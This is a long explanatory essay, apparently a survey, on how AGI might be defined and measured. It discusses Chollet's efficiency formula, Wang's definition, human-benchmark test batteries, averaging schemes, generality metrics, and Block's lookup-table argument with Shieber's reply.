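Suppose a single task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and ω and θ are both 1. Systems A and B both start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. They train on the same situations, and the simplest program that fits the training, combined with either initial system, leaves 500 bits missing, so GD is 0.5. The training contains 300 bits of relevant information. A absorbs them the first time, but B has to go through the material six times before it learns anything, so B receives 1,800 bits by Chollet's count. Both always end up solving the task equally well.

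System C does just as well without any training, because its developers built in 900 of the 1,000 bits. Only 100 bits can be missing, so its GD is at most 0.1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 |

On this task, A is four times as intelligent as B and at least nine times as intelligent as C. C's priors lower its score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by making the task less difficult for C. All three systems would score the same on a test of skill.

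Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and measuring how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, is more sceptical, and its author has never heard of anyone measuring generalisation. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even if one system is clearly more intelligent than another, it doesn't follow that intelligence has a natural unit or that every pair of systems can be ranked.

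Like Legg and Hutter's sentence, the formula needs a threshold before it can define AGI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide to the benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, sets that threshold at human level: "AGI is a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." This definition is easier to remember than Chollet's sentence, but it omits scope, priors and difficulty, which anyone applying it still has to specify.

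### Working with too little

Chollet's formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. A system that needed a million years of computing to learn a puzzle would score the same as one that learned it in a minute from the same information. Chollet suggests that others could add computing power, time, energy or risk to the formula.

Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" refers to three conditions. The system has a finite capacity, which it has to manage. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the longer it takes. It is also open, which means that nobody restricts the content of its tasks in advance.

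Wang chose "insufficient" over "limited" because it is stricter. A pocket calculator has limited memory but enough for every sum it accepts, and any system can avoid running out of resources by rejecting tasks that are too hard for it. A system that meets Wang's definition cannot reject them. It also cannot try every possibility, so the definition excludes exhaustive search and AIXI. Wang objects to Legg and Hutter's refusal to limit resources, pointing out that every intelligence test he knows of has a stated or implied time limit.

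Wang's other key word, "adapt", refers to the attempt, not the outcome. A system adapts if it adjusts its behaviour sensibly in light of its past experience, even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however impressive, although a system with a fixed ability is often simpler and more efficient in a stable environment.

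This makes Wang's definition hard to test, because a system can adapt well and still give a wrong answer, or give a right answer without adapting at all. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, proposes giving success at tasks slightly more weight, which would be closer to how people describe animals and human experts. Chen still counts Wang's definition among those closest to a consensus on intelligence in both humans and machines.

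Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI*, tried to state the consensus. He starts from two axioms, that an intelligent system can learn and that its computing resources are limited. He defines an AGI as a computer that is "adaptive to the open environment with limited computational resources" and "satisfies certain principles". In his definition of intelligence, he prefers "limited" to "insufficient" so that ordinary machine learning can qualify. For general intelligence, he adds the open environment, where a system with limited resources will inevitably have insufficient knowledge and resources. He considers the result almost equivalent to Wang's definition.

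Xu deliberately left the "certain principles" unspecified to cover everything researchers disagree about. A cognitive scientist might include planning and emotion, and a neuroscientist might include a rule for how connections between neurons change. Someone interested only in solving problems might add no principles, in which case the definition applies to a system whatever its architecture. With the neuroscientist's rule, architecture matters a great deal. Many researchers can therefore agree on Xu's definition without settling whether AGI is independent of implementation.

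The first axiom also has an awkward consequence. Xu says a typical machine-learning system is intelligent while its developers train it but not when they test it, because by then it has stopped learning. Most language models' internal settings are fixed once they are in use, yet the models can pick up a rule from examples in a conversation. Whether they qualify as intelligent depends on whether that counts as learning.

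### Novelty depends on training history

None of these definitions mentions neural networks, and Chollet's formula could in principle apply to a person or a hand-written program. But all three depend on what happened before the test. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), which proposes a test environment based on both Wang and Chollet, explains that "open" in Wang's theory means that nobody specifies the content of the tasks before the system has been developed. In Chollet's formula, P, E and GD all refer to the system's state at the start of training or during it. Systems A and C can give the same correct answer, so only their history can distinguish them.

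An examiner also has to decide when a system's experience begins. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer from grid puzzles, applies Chollet's term "skill acquisition" only to what happens within a puzzle. The few worked examples are the experience, and the rule is the new skill. Everything a language model learned from its training data then belongs to its priors. If the examiner starts counting experience before that training, the same material counts as experience. The choice can affect the score, because a slow learner's experience may count several times, whereas priors count only once.

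A huge amount of training data does not by itself disqualify a model. Chollet's formula hardly penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, so a logic puzzle could still be new to a model trained on every cookery book. The examiner has to know whether the model was also trained on similar puzzles. In principle, the model's parameters contain the answer, but nobody can calculate from them how much of a given solution they hold. Records of the training data are a rough substitute, but the developers of closed models generally publish neither the parameters nor the data.

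Outsiders sometimes find signs that a model was trained on material about a benchmark. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles from their own benchmark, they presented the coloured grids as plain numbers. The instructions didn't mention the benchmark or say which number stood for which colour, but the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The researchers concluded that its training data contained plenty of material about the benchmark. They could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose, or how much it had helped.

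### Ways to test without the records

The most common remedy is to keep the test secret. Competition organisers can enforce this strictly, but a company's model usually runs on the company's own computers, so testing it means sending the tasks there. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps a separate "semi-private" set of tasks for this purpose and accepts a small risk of leaks.

Keeping the test tasks secret does not stop a developer from training a model on tasks of the same type. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could work. A model invents puzzles in the style of the published ones and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model still hasn't seen the secret puzzles, but it has practised so many similar ones that it barely needs to adapt. The foundation believes that something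 like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. It now designs its secret tasks to differ from the public ones.

Examiners can also create the tasks after training has ended. In 2019 Chollet proposed that developers train a system on one game and that an independent referee then test it on variants the developers have never seen. The score would reflect how much experience the system needs to learn each variant. A system trained on Dota 2 might have to learn a rival game of the same genre, or at least some new characters. The variants cannot be in the training data, though the developers may have guessed what sort to expect.

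Someone must also decide whether a new task is different enough. *ARC-AGI-3* treats two of its environments as too similar if a program that solves both is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical version of Chollet's idea of difficulty. It requires no knowledge of any AI system, so it cannot show how far an environment is from what a particular model has already practised.

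Another possibility is to exclude specially prepared systems. Chollet's original rule was that a test should assume only the basic ideas about objects, agents, numbers and space that people are born with, and that nobody should use it on systems with more built-in knowledge. Applying this rule strictly would require the missing records. For its official ranking, the foundation settles for general-purpose models that, as far as it can tell, nobody has specially prepared for the test.

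With these methods, a failure is easier to interpret than a success. If people can solve a task at first sight and a model can't, the model hasn't matched them on that task, whatever its training contained, unless the harness caused the failure. A success may come from efficient learning or from preparation that the examiner doesn't know about. The better the developer guessed what would be on the test, the weaker the evidence that the model learns efficiently.

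In December 2024 Chollet suggested a criterion based only on what AI fails to do. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Applying this criterion doesn't require training records, because people can invent new tasks after each model is finished. But it doesn't specify how long people should search before concluding that no such tasks remain, and they may stop finding them because they have run out of ideas.

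## General intelligence measured against a human adult

Chollet's 2024 criterion for AGI compares machines with ordinary people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the human comparison in the definition itself, defining AGI as any AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the breadth of a system's skills, and proficiency is their depth. The definition sets no condition on how the system works, but on its own it provides no way to recognise AGI, so the paper adds a battery of tests.

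### Ten domains, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues chose a human yardstick because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also spent more than a century studying the components of human intelligence. They give many people many different tests, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treat each group as evidence of an underlying ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of these psychologists, arranges the abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

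The battery has ten domains derived from the theory's broad abilities. Each domain is divided into specific tasks and worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
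| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Remember some nonsense words and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
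| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Two domains deal most directly with new situations. On-the-spot reasoning covers problems that learned habits alone cannot solve, and long-term memory storage covers learning from recent experience. Together they are worth 20 points. One task, worth a single point, is to use feedback on earlier attempts to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. GPT-5 did not get that point. A system that failed at everything unfamiliar could still score 80, although an AGI must score 100. Chollet rejects skill as the unit of intelligence, so in his view many of those 80 points measure the wrong thing.

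The battery consists of task descriptions with some examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues note that fixed datasets rarely cover a whole ability and that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to a test. Examiners can instead use the best tests available at the time and rephrase the questions. The score therefore depends partly on the examiner. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores, and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable.

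When Hendrycks and colleagues published the framework in October 2025, they thought a score of 100 within a year was unlikely. Their project website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show how close later models have come. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expects GPT-5.4 to score higher, especially on memory, if it runs in a harness that lets it work as an agent.

### Keeping depth and breadth apart

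A total score of 57 can come from middling performance in every domain or from nearly full marks in six of them. Two years earlier, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed rating depth and breadth separately in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine definitions and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge capabilities and not processes, so an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. Scientists can measure what a machine does but have no agreed way to detect whether it is conscious, and Morris and colleagues consider what it does more important for judging its effects.

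"Levels of AGI" compares a system's performance on each task with that of adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent speakers. The exception is the lowest level, which compares the system with unskilled people.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
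| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistant Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A system is general if it can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its performance level is the one it reaches on most of those tasks. "Competent AGI", which Morris and colleagues consider closest to many earlier definitions, is therefore at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the breadth of language models already made them AGIs. Morris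 and colleagues agreed that breadth was crucial but also required reliable performance.

They included learning because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use in advance. This makes handling novelty a requirement for generality, though they leave open whether a system must always pass tests of it. They also don't specify which tasks make up the "wide range" or how many a system has to master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They describe a benchmark to which testers would keep adding new tasks, but they don't propose a specific one.

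*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, praises the framework for making generality explicit but notes that it has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or its choice of benchmarks. Benchmark choice, certification and future revisions remain linked to the institution that wrote the framework, which also builds the systems it would rate.

Morris and colleagues divide performance into levels but breadth into only two classes, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality is also a matter of degree, and that policymakers need to know the degree to forecast an agent's impact. Above a zero for systems that can do nothing, they propose five levels:

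1. The agent masters one task and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones. They place AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, here.
2. It masters a group of closely related tasks, as Waymo's self-driving cars do.
3. It works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level.
4. It works in most domains of human cognition.
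5. It can do every human cognitive task.

This scale separates a Go program from a self-driving car, though both would be "narrow" in the earlier framework. It is less precise at the top, where the question of AGI arises, because telling level 3 from level 4 requires listing the domains of human cognition and counting how many the agent covers. The scale also sets no threshold for "mastery" or for working "successfully" in a domain, so assigning a level of breadth still requires a judgement about depth.

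### When a strength hides a weakness

Turning a profile of abilities into one number requires deciding how much strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is equivalent to averaging the domain scores. A system that scores 90% in all ten domains averages 90%, and so does one that scores 100% in nine and 0% in the tenth. If that zero is for long-term memory storage, the second system has what Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of "amnesia", and its users have to explain everything again in each conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

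Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so one zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati treats it as one member of a family of averages. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

AGI_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score in the profile. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

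| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Average over p from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in all ten domains | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 in nine domains, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | about 36 |
| GPT-4, as Fourati reports it | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5, as Fourati reports it | 58 | 16 | 24 |

Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the total of 57. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean zero. The mean is 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using a number a thousand times larger, though still far below 1%, would roughly double the 16.

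Fourati argues mainly that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Human abilities also depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory. Fourati adds that a score of 24 is much closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are on different scales. The range of p is also a choice, and starting it at −2 would lower the score of any uneven profile.

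Under a strict rule about weaknesses, such as the geometric mean, a deaf adult might score zero overall for earning no points in auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Fourati's argument concerns "essential" faculties, so it needs a list of the abilities a general system must have, which "versatility" does not provide.

### Generality without a list of domains

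Every average over domains also depends on how the tasks are grouped. Splitting a weak domain in two lowers the average, while merging it with a strong one may hide the weakness. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, avoid this problem by ordering tasks by difficulty. An agent with limited resources cannot solve everything, so they call it fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty.

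They plot the share of problems an agent solves, ψ, against their difficulty, h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. A second quantity, M, is the same area with each part multiplied by its difficulty. The two together give the agent's spread, √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1 divided by the spread. Three imaginary agents show how it works:

| Problems solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
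|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| None below difficulty 5, all from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The agents are equally capable, but only the first is fully general. An agent that solved everything up to difficulty 50 would be just as general and ten times as capable. An assistant that could do every simple task and nothing else would also count as fully general, which fits the older meaning of "general" in AGI but not the popular one. A definition of AGI therefore needs to require a minimum capability as well as generality.

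Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on letter-series puzzles with 48 people and 12 computer programs. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet scored very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with this kind of pattern but failed easier ones with a different kind. An average score would have hidden these failures, but the measure revealed them without anyone having to divide the puzzles into domains.

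The measure still needs a scale of difficulty. For the letter series, the researchers used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, the quantity in Legg and Hutter's formula, and it predicted fairly well which puzzles people would find hard. Other tasks have several possible scales, and the choice can change the ranking. In a comparison of 419 programs that identify species of iris, the most general was a type of decision tree on one scale and a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, on another. The scale plays much the same role here as the reference machine does in universal intelligence. Researchers can also define difficulty by how many people fail a task, but then a system whose abilities are broad in some non-human way will look specialised.

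### General intelligence as a correlation

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean g, the common factor that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This factor describes differences within a population, rather than a person's breadth or lack of weaknesses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain that one cannot derive an individual's generality from g, and that a population with a strong g may still contain a few extreme specialists.

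*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlapping scores, every pair was positively correlated. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 90% of the variation. The usual figure for human test batteries is 40% to 60%.

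This is partly because later models did better than early ones at everything, which would make any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%, which is still high. Shared training data and developers' habit of improving models against the same well-known benchmarks may also contribute.

The "rise and fall" in the title comes from splitting the models by release date and analysing four benchmarks.

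| Models released | Number of models | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models specialised in step-by-step reasoning, which did especially well on problems that need a long search for the answer. Because the last group has only four models, Krakauer treats the finding as suggestive, not statistically confirmed. Newer models were also approaching the maximum score on some of these benchmarks. When all scores are near the top, they vary little and correlations become unreliable, so the fall may partly reflect tests that had become too easy.

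Even a secure result would not show how near any model was to AGI, because a set of uniformly poor models can have a very strong common factor, and the factor can weaken while every model improves. The study is more useful as a check on the human list of abilities. After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, grouped with a test of advanced science, while GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, grouped with a programming test. Hendrycks and colleagues would put both kinds of mathematics in one domain, as psychologists do for people, but the two did not form a single ability in these 19 models.

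### Which abilities, and which adult

Researchers who start from human psychology do not all arrive at the same list of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents Google DeepMind's successor to the Levels of AGI. It also has ten parts, and it also measures what a system accomplishes rather than how. The parts are perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

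Burnell and colleagues include learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition among their ten faculties, but not mathematics or writing, which together account for 20 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. They also leave out speed, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They still want examiners to measure it, but the seven points GPT-5 lost for speed would not appear in their profile. Both lists are reasonable summaries of research on the human mind, and the phrase "well-educated adult" gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

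The frameworks also compare systems with different groups of adults. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill in question. A system that knows a few hundred words of Finnish would beat most of a sample drawn from outside Finland but hardly any skilled Finnish speakers. Hendrycks and colleagues use a score of 100% to represent someone with mastery across all the tested abilities, which a college degree does not guarantee.

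Any standard that applies to every ability separately is also stricter than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so. Because they are related, the true share is higher, but it is still less than half, so most adults would fail.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, that their examples are specific to English and that other weights would be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and think some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. They also note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, and that a system may not need every human sense to behave intelligently.

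Researchers have practical reasons for keeping the human standard. Decades of research have identified human cognitive abilities and ways to test them. A machine that matched all of these abilities would be a historic milestone whatever else it could do. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would probably fail at some real tasks that most people manage, though they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cognitive tests to economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

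These are good reasons to use people as the benchmark for whether a machine can do what people do. They are less convincing as an account of generality, since a machine could adapt to many unfamiliar problems and still lose points for rhythm or drawing circles with a mouse. Tests designed for people also depend on the test-taker not having memorised the questions, so Burnell and colleagues want examiners to keep the tasks private and have an independent party check them.

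It is hard to assess a system's memory without considering how the system is built. Suppose a harness saves a user's grocery list to a file and gives it back to the model the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit that the same model then becomes more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if a calculator made its owner more intelligent. They also warn that tools can make results harder to interpret, because if a system looks up historical events online, the test measures its search ability rather than its memory. They offer no general rule and want examiners to consider each test separately, but they ask that the people in the comparison at least get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call using searches or very long inputs in place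 of lasting memory a "contortion" that hides a weakness. Whether the system has passed a memory test depends on where the list was stored, even though the user gets the right list either way.

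## The case that no definition is free of implementation

A definition of AGI may have to consider how a system works if the system's memory score depends on where it keeps a grocery list. Some critics hold that every definition of intelligence must do so. Ned Block argues that a machine with no intelligence could behave exactly like an intelligent one. Michael Timothy Bennett argues that software has no abilities of its own, because its success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the world around it. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems, so every system that learns well must start with built-in assumptions.

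### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) makes a one-sentence definition as strong as he can before attacking it. The definition equates conversational intelligence with "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to anything anyone might say. The word "capacity" lets the definition cover people who are paralysed or only pretending to be stupid. The definition mentions no judge, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's gullibility.

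He then describes a machine that meets the definition:

1. Consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of words.
2. A large team picks out all the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. The machine stores these strings. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
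4. After each further remark, it keeps only the strings that match the whole conversation so far, and continues in the same way.

The machine can pass any Turing test that lasts up to an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. The argument also applies beyond typed conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera and register only a finite number of different pictures, so a big enough table could also control a robot. The coffee test is therefore as vulnerable as the Turing test.

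Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he doesn't require a machine to work like a person. He imagines Martians who make films and write for scientific journals but whose minds work very differently from ours, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one way of producing behaviour, so a definition could satisfy him on this point by adding "without looking up the replies".

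Chollet similarly complained that ANALOGY's programmer, not the program, had really solved the puzzles. But his objection concerns a system's history, whereas Block's concerns its processing. Block adds in a footnote that the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident.

### How fast the table grows

Block knew that his machine would be enormous. He cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. After six sentences, there are already more possible strings than atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with one reply to each possible remark by the judge. Only the judge's 50 sentences add branches, but the tree still has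 10⁷⁵⁰ endings.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned this kind of count into a time limit. He estimates that English carries about five bits of information per word, or 16.7 bits a second at 200 words a minute. Each bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table must double in size almost 17 times for every second of the test. A test of t seconds needs about 2^(16.7 × t) bits of storage.

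| Length of test | Storage needed (bits) | What could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10⁵ | Any computer |
| 5.6 seconds | 10²⁸ | A machine a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre |
| 27 seconds | 10¹³⁵ | The largest store that could still answer in time, at the highest density |
| 37 seconds | 10¹⁸⁴ | The entire universe, at the highest density |
| 1 hour | 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ | Nothing |

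The comparisons come from calculations for a later paper, Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*. The "highest density" is one bit in each cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which storing anything would create a black hole. A store the size of the universe would be useless because a reply could take billions of years to arrive. If a signal has to cross the store's radius and return during the test, the largest useful store has a radius of 13.5 light-seconds and holds enough replies for 27 seconds of conversation.

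The result depends very little on the assumed size of the universe. If it were ten times as old, and therefore larger, the limit would rise by only 0.6 seconds. In his earlier paper, Shieber considers that he may have underestimated the universe's capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The table would then last for about 800 words, or four minutes.

Today's language models are far too small to be tables of this kind. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough for a complete table of less than three seconds of conversation. It may still have memorised a great deal, as Chollet suspects, but it cannot have memorised a reply for every possible conversation.

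### A limit on storage

Shieber's reply in effect adds a condition to the definition, that the system must produce its sensible replies without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A judge can check this without opening the machine, because no physical machine could store a complete table of replies for even a minute of conversation. A machine that can converse sensibly about anything for longer than that must produce its replies some other way.

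But a judge can try only a few conversations, and a table of just those few would be small. Shieber deals with this by treating the test as a statistical sample. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations. The probability that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Success on a random sample is therefore strong evidence of a general capacity, and a general capacity rules out the table. The argument fails if the machine's makers know the questions in advance, so, as Shieber points out, a transcript proves little to someone who did not conduct the test.

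Block anticipated such a condition and objected that anyone who adds it concedes his point, since a limit on how a system finds its replies concerns more than behaviour. He is right, but the condition does not specify an architecture. A brain, a neural network or a set of hand-written rules could meet it. Wang's definition also limits resources, for reasons unrelated to lookup tables. A definition can therefore include a resource limit and still be independent of material and architecture.

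Block also replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Shieber grants this. He maintains only that, given weak assumptions about physics, passing the test proves intelligence with a minute chance of error, and that Block's argument fails against this claim. He does not claim to rule out every other argument against the test.

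For definitions of AGI, the physical question matters more than the logical one, because a proposed use of a word can work well even if it would give the wrong answer in a universe with different physics. Block considered this defence too, writing in 1981 that it would carry some weight if anyone had given a reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful in science. Fruitfulness is also one of Carnap's requirements.

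A smaller machine may be a more serious threat. Block suggests combining a modest set of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's remarks into questions. Such a machine might do as well as a bored and inattentive person. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out this machine, because the machine has no complete table. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a fair version of the argument must use an exhaustive table, not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This seems right, because the more the machine relies on tricks, the less obvious it is that the machine is unintelligent.

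A storage limit also does not exclude a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body, because its storage need not grow as the conversation gets longer. Block called this machine "arguably" unintelligent as well, but according to Shieber, he later said that this claim went too far.

### Software, hardware and environment

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) starts from Leike and Hutter's proof that a badly chosen reference machine can ruin AIXI's performance. Bennett thinks the same problem affects every claim about intelligent software. Suppose f₁ is a program, f₂ the hardware that runs it, and f₃ the environment in which it succeeds or fails. The program's behaviour is f₂(f₁), and its success is f₃(f₂(f₁)). The environment includes the people who wanted something done and decide whether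 the system has done it.

A simple case shows why the order matters. Program P always sends the signal 0, and program Q always sends 1. Robot X turns left on 0 and right on 1, while robot Y does the opposite. A charging station is on the left.

| | Robot X | Robot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Program P | Finds the charger | Misses it |
| Program Q | Misses it | Finds the charger |

Neither program is better at finding the charger, and moving the charger to the right would reverse all four results. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, concludes that claims about success based on f₁ alone are pointless. He calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. Bennett writes that AI has replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

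This conclusion is too strong for many ordinary programs. P and Q fail because they don't adjust to the results of their actions. A program that detected it was moving away from the charger and changed its signal would succeed in both robots. Leike and Hutter's proof implies that no program can cope with every conceivable interpreter, but engineers design computers to run the same program in the same way. For current models, the harness usually varies more than the chips, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much difference the harness can make. A claim about software alone is therefore incomplete, but stating the range of hardware and surroundings in which it is supposed to hold makes it meaningful.

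Bennett's solution is to define adaptability for the whole system. A task consists of a body, an environment and a set of goals. System A is more adaptable than system B if it completes every task that B completes and some others. An AGI is then "a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". Bennett chooses a scientist because the job requires planning experiments, learning about cause and effect, and deciding when to explore and when to use existing knowledge.

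In Bennett's formal theory, a task consists of possible inputs and the outputs that count as correct. Several policies usually fit the examples a system has seen, and it has to choose one that will also work on new cases. AIXI favours the simplest explanation, but how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to describe it. Bennett instead favours the "weakest" policy, the one compatible with the largest number of possible outcomes, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this choice raised the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest policy.

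### Has the boundary only moved?

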